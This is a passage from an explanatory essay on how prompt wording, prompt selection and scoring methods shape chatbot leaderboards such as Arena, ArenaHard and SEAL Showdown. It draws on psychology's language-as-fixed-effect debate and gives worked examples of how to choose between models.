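Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation, under the names "is_direct_battle" and "same_org_indicator". In outline, the formula becomes:

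log-odds that the left model wins = score gap + a × (direct battle) + b × (company match)

"Direct battle" is 1 for a converted chat and 0 otherwise. "Company match" is 1 if only the left model shares a company with the earlier turns, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 if both or neither do. The computer estimates a and b, along with the models' scores, from the votes. If left-hand models win more converted battles than their scores predict, the estimate of a accounts for the excess.

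The two biases do different kinds of harm. A preference for the left doesn't favor any model in the long run if the site assigns sides at random, but it makes models look more alike. Suppose a model would win 70% of its battles without this preference, and being on the left multiplies its odds of winning by 1.5. The model would win 78% on the left and 61% on the right, an average of 69%, and its lead would shrink from 147 points to 142. Not every arena shows this preference. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that on Compar:IA, an arena run in France, the model in the first position won 49.94% of decisive battles. Perhaps people whom Arena interrupts while they work are quicker to accept the first answer they read.

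The company advantage can bias the ranking. If people use one company's models for most Direct chats, that company's models will more often continue a conversation that one of its own models began. The correction should remove the average advantage, but it uses the same value of b for every company. LMArena's earlier results, which were clear for Gemini and mixed for OpenAI, suggest that a single value may correct too little for some companies and too much for others. The new terms also do not correct for the change in the prompts, so a model that is good at long coding requests still gains from that change.

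Scale AI's SEAL Showdown has a similar problem because one answer always comes from the model that the user was already talking to. Its formula has a term for that model, but the term would include both the benefit of continuing its own conversation and any loyalty from a user who chose it, and the votes don't separate the two.

Models usually continue conversations that contain their own earlier answers. An arena that gives both models an earlier answer that neither wrote treats them equally, but it tests them in a situation that most users rarely create.

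### System prompts and formatting instructions

Even in the first turn of a conversation, the two models may not receive the same text, because Arena lets each developer choose a system prompt. Some services also rewrite what the user typed. By default, DALL-E 3 sent each request through GPT-4, which added detail before the image model received it. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, this hidden rewriting removed 58% of the improvement over DALL-E 2, mostly because GPT-4 added things that weren't in the target picture or changed the user's meaning.

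Letting each developer choose a system prompt rewards those who search hardest for a good one. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen studied this on a leaderboard for embedding models, where contributors may supply their own prompts. When they gave one model its best prompt and left the others on their defaults, the ranks changed noticeably. They point out that a well-meaning developer could cause this just by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

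Using one system prompt for every model would make the inputs identical, but the prompt could still suit some models better than others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested system prompts tuned for one model on other models, using a logical inference test. The other models' accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. About 90% of their individual answers stayed the same, so the effect was small, but it came from the choice of which model's prompt to use.

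Leaving out the instructions isn't neutral either. Scale AI used the models' raw output in Showdown and didn't ask them to use Markdown, the simple code that chat applications turn into headings, bold text and lists. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often answered in plain text, and they ranked lower. When Scale adjusted the scores for Markdown, one form of style control, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. o4-mini's score also rose, but it stayed twelfth. Scale acknowledges that the missing instruction may have distorted the results. One sentence asking for Markdown might have helped these two models a lot and done little for models that already used it. That would be a model-by-wording interaction in the part of the prompt that users never see.

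For models that work as agents, the hidden part is larger. Messing calls the system prompt, tools and control program that surround a model a "harness". Messing analysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models, using six harnesses, at the command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. Some harnesses suited particular models, with a typical effect of 3.5 percentage points after accounting for the general strength of each. The published leaderboard's margins of error, which covered only repeated attempts at the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing also allowed for a different choice of tasks and harness, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs, even though every model in that ranking had used the same harness.

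## How can prompts be taken into account after the votes are in?

Once people have voted, a site can still decide which prompts count and how much, or let the models' scores depend on the prompt. Some methods use a single label for each prompt, while others use its full text.

### Leaving prompts out

A filter uses the prompt only to decide whether the vote counts. Arena's limit on frequent prompts relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text. Texts that differ in wording usually get different hashes, so the limit catches prompts repeated word for word but tends to miss the same request in different words. It could miss many of the 205 strawberry questions that Jung and colleagues found, which differ slightly in wording.

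Another filter removes conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, for example by typing "What is your name?". A language model labels these conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes. The filter for misplaced picture requests dates from August 2025, when Google released its image model "nano-banana". The model attracted people who wanted pictures, and some of them typed their requests where the models could only write text. The rankings barely changed when Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026.

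The February 2026 filter on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard removes "noisy or underspecified prompts", which treats poor wording as a defect in the data. Arena's stated aim is more reliable rankings, and the filter may well achieve that, because a vague request leaves both models guessing and the vote may depend on which guess was luckier. But if one model is consistently better at guessing what people mean, the filter also removes evidence of a real difference.

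The earlier example of terse and detailed prompts shows how much filtering could matter. Model A beats model B on 65% of terse prompts and 45% of detailed ones, so it leads by 35 rating points when the two kinds are equally common. If a filter drops 60% of the terse prompts as underspecified, terse prompts make up 29% of those left, A's overall win rate falls from 55% to 50.7%, and its lead shrinks to 5 points.

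### A leaderboard for each kind of prompt

A site can sort prompts into groups and fit separate Bradley-Terry scores to each group, instead of removing prompts. Arena does this for languages and for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. In November 2025 it added eight leaderboards for occupational fields, including law, medicine and business, and another called Expert. Expert covers the 5.5% of prompts that stand out for depth of reasoning and specificity, while the older Hard category covers about a third. Arena reports that Expert separates models more sharply.

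How specific a prompt is depends partly on its wording. A doctor who types a difficult question in six words might not count as an expert, while a colleague who writes out the same question in full would.

Rankings can differ a lot between groups. Jung and colleagues ranked the models in the 2025 release by win rate within each of their 53 categories and compared each ranking with the overall one. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and applied engineering, but only 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax M1 came 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses. Luck can't explain that win rate of 82%, give or take 6 points, but win rates don't account for the strength of a model's opponents.

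Scores based on smaller groups of votes are less certain. A model with 20,000 votes has a margin of about ±5 points by the simple calculation in the second section. If 5.5% of those votes were on Expert prompts, its margin on those prompts would be about ±21 points. Sharper differences between the models partly offset this wider margin.

### When the labels change

A category also depends on the program that assigns the labels. In 2025 the share of prompts in Arena's instruction-following category dropped steeply, and LMArena attributed most of the drop to replacing its labeling model, Llama 3 70B, with DeepSeek V3.

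LMArena had tested the candidates on a small set of prompts that four larger models had also labeled. A prompt counted as belonging to a category if at least two of the four models put it there. DeepSeek V3 had higher precision for instruction following, meaning that a larger share of the prompts it put in the category belonged there. It also had lower recall, meaning that it missed more of the prompts that belonged.

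Suppose that 200 of 1,000 prompts belong to a category. One labeling model picks 300 prompts and is right about 180 of them, which gives a precision of 60% and a recall of 90%. A stricter model picks 150 and is right about 140, which gives a precision of 93% and a recall of 70%. Switching from the first model to the second halves the size of the labeled category, even though the prompts are the same.

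The rankings within a category can also shift, because the prompts that only the looser labeling model included may have favored different models. In October 2025, Arena narrowed its coding category by removing prompts that only looked like code, such as text with Markdown formatting. It also relabeled the old data, which keeps the category consistent over time but changes past results. The four models whose labels served as the reference in LMArena's test could also all make the same mistakes, since LMArena doesn't describe any human check of those labels.

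### Reweighting the groups

Once prompts are grouped, anyone can estimate a ranking for a different mix of prompts by taking a weighted average of each model's win rates across the groups, as in the coding example in the second section.

Jung and colleagues built an interface that updates the ranking of models when a user changes how much each category of prompt counts. The user picks categories, reads sample prompts to check that they are relevant, and sets the weights. In the researchers' example, a company that makes a tutoring application drops software development and gives more weight to explanations for teenagers. Ten people with experience of AI work tried the interface, which is enough to show that people can use it but not that it helps them choose better models.

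Reweighting makes results less precise when it relies heavily on a small group. If legal prompts make up 2% of 10,000 votes and a law firm wants them to count for 30%, each legal vote must count 15 times as much as before, and every other vote about 0.7 times. The usual formula for the equivalent number of equally weighted votes is:

effective votes = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

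Here that leaves the equivalent of about 2,000 votes, so the margin of error more than doubles. Reducing a large group's share loses much less precision. Cutting coding from 30% of the votes to 4.2%, its share on ChatGPT in June 2025, leaves the equivalent of about 7,600 votes.

The weights also correct only for differences that the groups capture. After matching two collections of prompts by topic, Suh and Chang could still tell them apart about three quarters of the time. A law firm's own prompts may differ from Arena's legal prompts just as much.

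### When groups prefer different models

An average can put a model first even if one group of users strongly prefers another model. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranking with a lottery, which gives each model a probability of being chosen. A maximal lottery sets these probabilities so that no model would beat the lottery's choice more than half of the time. A model that beats every other model gets 100%. The method also works when preferences aren't transitive. For example, if three models beat one another in a circle by equal margins, each gets a third.

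The trouble is that the probabilities can jump when the prompt mix changes slightly. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups of users:

| Win rate | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against Model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against Model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against Model 3 | 80% | 20% |

If 51% of votes come from the English group, Model 1 narrowly beats Model 3 overall and gets all of the lottery's probability. If 49% do, Model 3 narrowly beats Model 1, and the three models form a cycle. The lottery then works out to about 49.5% each for Models 1 and 3 and 1% for Model 2.

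Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the worst result in any group. Always choosing Model 1 gives a worst result of 20%, among Spanish users who compare it with Model 3. Choosing Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third raises the worst result to 40%, because Model 2 does well where Model 1 does poorly. A setting controls how far the groups' shares may move from those in the data. The figures here allow any mix of groups.

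They tested the method on Arena votes grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes not used in the calculation, the worst-served groups did better under the robust lottery and the best-served did slightly worse.

The lottery suits a company that can offer several models, but it doesn't produce a leaderboard. It also gives a small group as much protection as a large one when any mix is allowed. Polish and English users may differ in their tastes, their tasks and the way they write prompts, and the lottery protects Polish users without identifying which of these differences matters.

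### A leaderboard for a single prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method from 2025, predicts a leaderboard from the text of a single prompt, without sorting prompts into groups. It trains a language model to produce a Bradley-Terry score for every model being ranked on that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts the difference between two models' scores into a predicted win rate. Training adjusts the language model so that its predictions give real votes a higher probability.

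One vote per prompt is enough for training because the program learns from similar prompts. Averaging its predicted scores over a set of prompts gives a leaderboard for that set. A company could enter its customers' prompts and get a ranking without collecting any votes.

On Chatbot Arena data, the predictions described models' performance better than the single averaged leaderboard did. The method can also power a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted score, and one such router reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. Arena (2026) has since released a router called Max, which draws on more than five million votes.

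Another attempt to choose models from the prompt alone gained almost nothing. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* predicted features of ten models' answers, such as length and accuracy, and used them to pick the model whose answer the average user should like best. These picks beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models, an estimated 50% of the time, and a neural network did no better. But the predictions were based on fewer than 5,000 prompts, which may be too few to learn from.

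Prompt-to-Leaderboard takes the prompt's text as input, so it can respond to wording that no category label records. It might produce a different leaderboard for each of the three Lisbon prompts from the first section. That wouldn't show that the wording caused the differences, because people who write tersely may also ask for different things.

Suppose model A beats B on 60% of coding prompts and 45% of casual ones, however people word them. If 60% of terse prompts are about coding, A wins 54% of battles on terse prompts. If only 20% of conversational prompts are about coding, A wins 48% of battles on those. Terse wording seems to help A even though it has no effect. A program that reads the whole prompt can separate the effect of topic from that of wording if it sees enough terse casual prompts and enough conversational coding ones. It can't separate out the effects of things the text doesn't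 show, such as the patience or tastes of people who write in a hurry.

### Letting the votes correct the predictions

Prompt-to-Leaderboard still assumes the Bradley-Terry formula for each prompt, and trustworthy confidence intervals are hard to calculate for such a flexible program. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) avoids the formula and uses the real votes to correct the predictions.

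A machine-learning program first predicts how every pair of models would do on every prompt. For a simple average win rate, the estimate is then:

estimate = average over all prompts of (predicted result + correction)

correction = (actual vote − predicted result) / chance that the site showed this pair

The correction is zero for prompts on which the pair didn't meet. Say the program predicts that A would beat B on 60% of 10,000 prompts. The pair had a 1% chance of meeting on each prompt and met on 100, of which A won 55. Each of those votes stands for 100 prompts, so the average correction is −5 percentage points and the estimate is 55%.

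The prompts add nothing in this case, because the votes alone already gave 55%. They help when two models have been compared on an unusual mix of prompts. In the second section's example, two entries for the same model ended up 31 points apart because the share of coding prompts had changed. This method estimates both entries' results over the same full set of prompts, so in principle they should score about the same.

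In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true average win rates 94% of the time, compared with 17% for intervals from the uncorrected predictions. Frauen and colleagues also applied the method to 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts and 20 models. They described each prompt with a toxicity score and 100 numbers that summarize which words it contains. The rankings largely agreed with an earlier published ranking, so for these data the method changed the stated certainty more than the order of the models.

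The estimates become unstable if some pairs of models are almost never compared on some kinds of prompt, because a few votes then get very large weights. The method also assumes that, for a given kind of prompt, whether a vote exists is unrelated to which answer the user would have preferred. Voting on Arena is voluntary, and users may skip it more often when they dislike both answers or can't tell them apart.

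A site can also use the prompt while it is still collecting votes. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) choose which two models to compare on each prompt according to how uncertain the result is. They identified the best model for each kind of prompt with fewer comparisons than random pairing needed. Frauen and colleagues derived a similar rule, but in their simulations it reduced the error in average win rates by only about 8%, which is within the margin of error.

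### Style control adjusts the answers

Arena's best-known adjustment, style control, concerns the answers instead of the prompts. Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so a model can gain votes through presentation. To correct for this, Arena adds terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation, in much the same way as it corrects for answers that continue a conversation begun by a model from the same company:

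log-odds that A wins = score gap + a × (difference in length) + b × (difference in formatting)

Arena measures each answer's length, counts its headings, lists and bold text, and estimates a and b from the votes. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would compare if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Length has a large effect on votes. *The Value of Personalization* estimates that an answer one standard deviation longer than another wins 60% of the time if the two are otherwise alike. A model whose answers were always that much longer would lead an otherwise similar model by about 68 points on Arena's scale.

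The same approach can't correct for the prompt's own style, because both models receive the same prompt and the difference in prompt length is always zero. Correcting for wording would require estimating its effect on each model separately, by giving every model one score for terse prompts and another for detailed ones. This means grouping the prompts or modelling their text.

Style control also applies the same correction to every prompt, although people want longer answers to some requests than to others. In the personalization study, the 60% figure rose to 66% for prompts that scored one standard deviation higher on one of three summary measures of their content. Arena stopped using style control by default on its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

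Some differences in length also result from how well a model interprets the prompt. If someone types "lisbon 3 days me + 6yo, cheap. plan?" and one model correctly infers that they want a short list, its answer will be shorter. Style control will then raise the model's score as if the shorter length had been a disadvantage, even if the model won because its answer was short.

### Giving old prompts to new models

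The methods so far rely on users' votes. Researchers can also collect new answers to the users' prompts, which is how ArenaHard works. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. They sorted the rest into 4,000 topics.

GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and relevance to the real world. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged less than five. They chose 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each to make a fixed test of 500 prompts.

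To test a model on ArenaHard, an LLM judge compares the model's answer to each prompt with an older GPT-4 model's answer. The judge does this twice, with the answers in opposite positions. Testing a model costs about $20. Among 20 leading models, ArenaHard could confidently separate 87% of pairs, compared with 23% for MT-Bench. Singh and colleagues cited a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. That figure comes from Li and colleagues' summary, while Li and colleagues' main comparison gives a rank correlation of 93.2%.

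ArenaHard keeps the users' own wording but selects for clearly written prompts. To earn the point for specificity, a prompt must ask for a well-defined output and leave no ambiguity. The terse Lisbon note would lose that point, and losing another would exclude it. Requests for travel plans probably wouldn't be selected however they were worded, since most of the selected prompts are technical problems.

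Selection makes a big difference to the ranking. Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and compared the selected prompts with 250 WildChat prompts chosen at random. The ranking from the selected prompts had a 91.5% correlation with Arena's, compared with 45.5% for the random prompts. The random prompts were still hard enough to separate 76% of the pairs of models, but they often put the models in a different order from Arena's. This may be because ordinary requests favor different models, or because the LLM judge agrees less with people on easy requests.

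The judge is a weakness in any case, because LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, as Arena reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026). Fixed prompts also remove the arena's protection against memorization, and Cohere showed in an experiment how much a model's score on this test can rise after training on arena data.

### Ten answers to every prompt

*The Value of Personalization* went further by collecting answers from all ten of its models to each of 4,916 English prompts from Arena, using existing answers where possible. Nine of the models also answered 497 of the prompts five times. These repeated answers made it possible to separate a model's strength on a prompt from luck, which can't be done from a log with one battle per prompt.

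A model's performance varied about as much from prompt to prompt as between repeated answers to the same prompt, with standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.56 on the log-odds scale. A shift of one standard deviation from either source would turn an even match into one that the better answer wins about 63% of the time.

Luck is easy to mistake for a good match between model and prompt. The study also tested a program that read ten models' answers to each prompt and picked the one the average user should like best. These picks beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's own answer an estimated 54% of the time. But when all ten answers came from Gemini, the program's picks won 56% of the time, so using ten different models helped no more than giving one model ten tries. Different models were more useful when the program also had information about the user's tastes. The win rate then rose to 65% with ten models and 61%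 with ten Gemini answers.

No one voted on the new answers. The study used 115,396 Arena battles to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, tables and other features, then used those estimates to score the answers. The scores leave out anything else that makes a reader prefer an answer, such as a joke that works or a recommended hotel that is actually near the beach, so models could look more alike on a given prompt than they do to users. The accuracy ratings also came from a language model.

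### The same task in other words

Every method here starts from the wording the user chose. Filters and groups determine how much a terse prompt counts. Prompt-to-Leaderboard can predict the result of a reworded prompt, but only by inference from other people's tasks. ArenaHard and the ten-model panel add new answers to the original prompts. None of these methods shows how the battle over the Lisbon trip would have gone if the parent had written two polite sentences instead of eight hurried words.

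Researchers could reword the panel's 4,916 prompts and ask all ten models again, though the people who wrote the prompts wouldn't be available to judge the new answers.

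## Should prompt wording be controlled or left as users write it?

Evaluators can use one fixed wording for every model, average over many wordings, leave the wording to users, or collect a fixed set of users' prompts and reword them. Much of the disagreement over which to choose arises because people want different things from a score.

### Four positions

According to Mizrahi and colleagues, the static benchmarks MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM use one prompt template per task for every model. The best argument for this is that other people can repeat the test. If two laboratories get different scores for the same model, the wording can't be the reason. Fixed tests are also cheap, as acknowledged by Chiang and colleagues, who founded Chatbot Arena because they thought such tests missed too much. The choice of template may also seldom matter, since Hua and colleagues found that model rankings mostly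 stay the same when the template changes, provided a language model marks the answers.

Mizrahi and colleagues want evaluators to use many wordings instead. A single template may suit one model better than others, and a tester who uses only that template can't tell. One benchmark they used, LMENTRY, already averages over three templates. Using more wordings needn't add much human work. They checked their automatic paraphrases by hand, but the rankings were almost the same when they left the faulty ones in.

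Chiang and colleagues are the main defenders of letting users word their own prompts. Their site offered no preset prompts because they wanted inputs that represent real use. On this view, a model should be able to handle the way people write. A model that misreads hastily written prompts should lose votes, and tidying up the prompts first would hide the fault.

Nobody seems to have defended the fourth option in full, or tried it on arena prompts. ArenaHard freezes users' prompts but doesn't reword them, while most rewording experiments started from benchmark questions. Rewording frozen user prompts would keep tasks that people really had, and would let a tester send the Lisbon request to every model in terse, conversational and structured form. However, frozen prompts can leak into training data, and the parent who wanted the trip would not be available to judge the answers.

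### Twenty nouns and a whole language

Psychologists who study language have argued about a similar problem for decades. Suppose an experimenter times readers on 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people read nouns faster. Some words take longer than others for reasons unrelated to grammar. If reading times have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds from word to word, the two sets will typically differ by about 13 milliseconds by chance alone, because 40 × √(2/20) = 13. Adding readers doesn't help, because they will all find the same set quicker. With a thousand readers the result will look very reliable, but another 20 nouns and 20 verbs might reverse it.

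The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake in a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A factor is a fixed effect if the experiment includes every case that the conclusion is about, such as the two models in a comparison. It is a random effect if the cases are a sample from a larger set, as voters are. Researchers were treating the readers in their experiments as a sample but the words as the whole language. Clark's web page *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration* describes the resulting claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". The 1973 paper said that "almost everyone" had made the mistake, in a line quoted by the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing*.

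Clark's remedy combines two tests:

min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

F₁ compares the difference between nouns and verbs with the variation between people, and F₂ compares it with the variation between words. Both are close to 1 when nouns and verbs don't differ. With a thousand readers, F₁ might be 25 while F₂ is still 1. The formula then gives 25/26, or 0.96, so the result is no longer evidence of a difference.

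A benchmark that uses one template tests only one wording, however many questions it contains. The tester can't use it to estimate the effect of wording, because that requires comparing results across different wordings.

Later researchers accepted the problem but disputed the remedy. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which there was no real effect. In extreme cases the usual tests gave false alarms at least ten times as often as they should, which would be at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%. But Clark's test was too cautious when the items varied little, and would miss real effects. Similarly, if paraphrasing prompts barely changes the results on some kind of task, a large allowance for wording could hide real differences between models.

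Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that some experiments don't need a separate analysis of the items. If the experimenter matches the items, or uses every item equally often in both conditions, an unusually hard word can't favor either condition. A battle is similarly matched, because both models get the same prompt. A later paper, *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003), considers cases in which only some of the items show the effect. In an arena, a model might win on terse prompts but not on detailed ones, and matching doesn't address that difference.

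Another solution is to give every participant different items. The variation between items then becomes part of the variation between participants, so the ordinary margin of error includes it, as R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* explains. Arenas do this by default, since nearly every voter brings a new prompt, and this is an advantage over a benchmark with one template. But the article also warns that a result applies only to the pool the items came from, which for an arena is the prompts its own users type.

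### Sampling situations as well as people

An earlier psychologist, Egon Brunswik, was mainly concerned with where the items should come from. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), he objected that psychologists sampled people carefully but did not take the same care in sampling the situations they put them in.

In one experiment, 25 judges looked at photographs of 46 students in the army and rated traits such as intelligence and likability. Brunswik treated the students as the sample. He averaged the judges' ratings, compared them with other measures of the students, and remarked that a single judge would have served as well. Measuring how well people judge faces in general would require more faces, because more judges would only improve the estimate of how people see these 46.

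Another study examined how accurately people judge the size of objects. The experimenter interrupted one person at irregular moments in daily life and asked about whatever the person was looking at. Hoffrage and Hertwig contrast this with a laboratory version in which the experimenter controlled the objects' size, distance and color. Brunswik admitted that the everyday sample might not represent life perfectly, but thought it came closer than any laboratory design could.

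Leaving prompts as users write them is a form of what Brunswik called representative design. It preserves the combinations of features that occur naturally in prompts, which a laboratory experiment often breaks up, for example by adding typos to an otherwise careful prompt. The drawback is that nobody can tell which feature made a response worse.

Clark's argument is about how many wordings a test needs, and Brunswik's is about which ones. A hundred paraphrases written by GPT-3.5 Turbo would satisfy Clark, and the results would generalize to other paraphrases by GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they wouldn't satisfy Brunswik, because few people write like that. An arena does much better on both counts because it has many wordings written by real people. However, in a passage quoted by the Brunswik Society (2022), Brunswik asked for samples from "well-defined" environments, and nobody has defined the population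 that arena prompts are supposed to represent.

Brunswik also acknowledged that a fully representative design would need research projects "of a magnitude hitherto unheard of in experimental psychology", so he expected more hybrids of representative and controlled designs. Taking a fixed set of users' prompts and rewording them would be such a hybrid.

### The case for leaving wording alone

The argument for leaving wording to arena users has four premises:

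1. A score should cover the wordings that users really write.
2. An arena collects a fair sample of those wordings.
3. Both models in a battle get the same text.
4. Any effect of wording that remains averages out over many votes.

If all four are true, there is no reason to interfere, because the score already describes how the models compare for a typical user.

Premise 1 is about purpose, so evidence can't settle it. It is reasonable for a public chatbot but wrong for a company that writes its own prompts. Even with a chatbot, people may adapt their prompts to the model they use, as they did with image generators. If they do, the wordings that matter most for a model are the ones its regular users would settle into. An arena's measure is slightly different, because its prompts come from people who don't know which model they are writing to.

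Premise 2 is the weakest. The prompts that Jung and colleagues sorted lean heavily toward programming compared with those on ChatGPT, though not compared with those on Claude.ai. Suh and Chang found that matching topics removed little of the difference between arena conversations and ordinary ones. No study has compared the wording of arena prompts with that of a random sample of prompts people type elsewhere.

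Premise 3 holds for the user's first message because both models receive the same text, but that text can still help one model more than the other.

Premise 4 is true of individual quirks but false of shared habits. Suppose model A would win 50% of battles on ordinary people's prompts but wins 55% on the arena, because arena users write in a way that suits it. Collecting more votes on the arena won't remove this 5-point error. A random sample of ordinary people's prompts with only 100 votes would also have a typical error of 5 points, since √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, so it would be about as accurate as a million arena votes.

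Premise 4 therefore depends on premise 2. If arena wordings were a fair sample, a lasting advantage for A would belong in the score, since ordinary users would give A the same advantage. Otherwise, the advantage is an error of unknown size. The evidence from paraphrasing suggests the error could be small when people differ only in phrasing. It could be much larger when they also differ in how many mistakes they make and how many facts they leave out.

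### The case for one fixed wording

The argument for a single template is that every model gets the same text, anyone can repeat the test, and one wording can represent the others, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between the models.

A fixed template makes the test repeatable, which is a real strength that arenas lack. But giving every model identical text has the same limit as in a battle, because the wording may suit one model better. With a fixed template, that model benefits on every question, so the advantage can't average out as it can across many users' prompts.

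The argument's weak premise is that one wording can represent the others. This holds fairly well on some tests with right answers. When Hua and colleagues used a language model to mark the answers, the average rank correlation between templates was 0.81 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and higher on some other tests. But rankings were much less stable on very hard science questions and on the request for an alien creature. There is also no comparable test of whether people's preferences between two pieces of advice, or two stories, stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

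A benchmark's original template may not be typical either. Mizrahi and colleagues compared one benchmark's original templates with paraphrases, using four OpenAI models on ten tasks. In 72.5% of cases, the model did better with the original than with the average paraphrase. Davinci, the oldest of the four, scored 21 points higher on average with the original. Benchmark authors may write clearer instructions than a paraphrasing program does, but Mizrahi and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that models do better on instructions they have seen in training. If so, a famous template favors developers whose training data include it.

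Evaluating a model with a single prompt wording is fine as long as nobody generalizes from the result. "Model A scored 82% with this template" can be accurate, but omitting "with this template" is a mistake because it implies that the score applies to other wordings too.

### What the score is for

The invented Lisbon marks from the sixth section show how the winner can depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Model A scored 60 with the terse wording, 70 with the conversational one and 80 with the structured one. Model C scored 66, 67 and 68. Suppose 60% of users write tersely, 30% conversationally and 10% in the structured style.

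| What someone wants to know | How to treat wording | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result for a typical user | Weight each wording by how often users write it | 65 | 66.5 |
| The best result a skilled user can get | Find the best wording for each model | 80 | 68 |
| The worst likely result | Search for wordings that cause trouble | 60 | 66 |
| Why the models differ | Change only the wording and repeat each answer | gains 20 from terse to structured | gains 2 |

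C is slightly better for a typical user, but a test that uses paraphrases with equal weights would wrongly pick A, which has the higher average across the three wordings. Leaving wording to users makes most sense in this situation, provided that the sample is fair.

A comparison meant to reflect skilled users should allow different wording for each model, because someone who has used a model for months knows how to ask it for things and would ask another model differently. The tester should search for each model's best wording separately, with equal effort, and then check the winning wordings on new tasks, since the best of many scores is partly luck. Arena votes can't show how well each model does with its own best wording, because each battle uses one wording for both models.

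The worst likely result is hard to find by sampling. If one wording in 1,000 makes a model fail badly, a test with 12 templates has about a 1% chance of including such a wording, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 random wordings. Deliberately adding typos, blank lines or irrelevant background finds failures much faster, but testers have to count failures on real prompts to learn how often users will run into them. Battles are poorly suited to finding or counting failures because they compare two answers, and a bad answer can win against a worse one.

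Testers need to control prompt wording to find out why two models' results differ. If one model loses on terse prompts, the tester can send the same tasks in every wording, with the same facts in every version, and collect several answers to each. This separates the effect of wording from the effects of the task, missing information and chance, which are mixed together in an arena's log. However, this experiment will often predict typical results poorly, because it includes combinations of task and wording that users seldom write.

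### A public chatbot

Suppose the operator of a free public chatbot wants to choose between two models. Users will type whatever they like, so the typical result matters most, and the chatbot's own users are a better source of prompts than an arena. The operator can pick 2,000 of them at random and offer each one comparison during an ordinary chat, much as SEAL Showdown does. Limiting each person to one comparison keeps a few heavy users from dominating the result. If everyone votes, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points of win rate, or 15 points on Arena's scale.

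That is wider than the margin for most leading models on Arena, but the sample comes from the right population. Some people will decline to vote, and they may write differently from those who accept. An arena has the same problem with people who never visit it, and it has no record of their prompts. The chatbot's operator has everyone's prompts, so it can check whether the voters' prompts are typical and reweight the votes if they aren't.

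Rewording prompts is less important. With permission, the operator could add the kinds of errors its users make to a few hundred of the prompts, to see whether either model sometimes fails badly. It should also repeat the comparison some months after switching models, because people may have changed how they write by then.

For a chatbot that does many jobs, Mizrahi and colleagues suggest using their score that combines best and average results. A would rank first on this score, but C is better for users who mostly write tersely. The score makes more sense for a service that rewrites its users' prompts or coaches people to write better ones, because its users might get close to A's best result.

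### One template, a million times a day

A company might use a language model to sort customers' emails into complaints, orders and questions. Its software would put each of a million emails a day into the same template and send it to the model.

Clark's objection doesn't apply to this template. The company will never use another wording, so the template is a fixed effect, and an average over 100 paraphrases would include 99 prompts that the company doesn't send. But the emails are a sample, and future ones will be different, so the company should fix the template and test it on randomly chosen real emails, with their typos and missing details left in.

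A company comparing models should choose a prompt template for each one. To reduce the number of answers needed for this search, Mizrahi and colleagues tested OpenAI's models in stages. They tried every template on ten examples, tried the best 100 on another ten, and then ran the best ten on all the remaining examples. With 175 templates and 100 examples, this takes 3,550 answers instead of 17,500. A company that tries a new model with the template it tuned for its old one gives the old model an advantage.

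The rigid marking that Hua and colleagues criticise may be appropriate here, because another program reads the answers. If that program expects the single word "complaint" and the model outputs "This customer seems unhappy", the email goes to the wrong place. The company should mark the test with the program it will use, even if that program is too strict, or fix the program first.

Small differences are worth measuring at this volume, since one percentage point of accuracy affects 10,000 emails a day. Suppose one model sorts 95% correctly and the other 94%. If each model gets its own random set of 1,000 emails, the typical error in the difference is also about one point, so the test can't reliably tell them apart. With 10,000 emails each, the typical error falls to about a third of a point. Using the same emails for both models would reduce it further.

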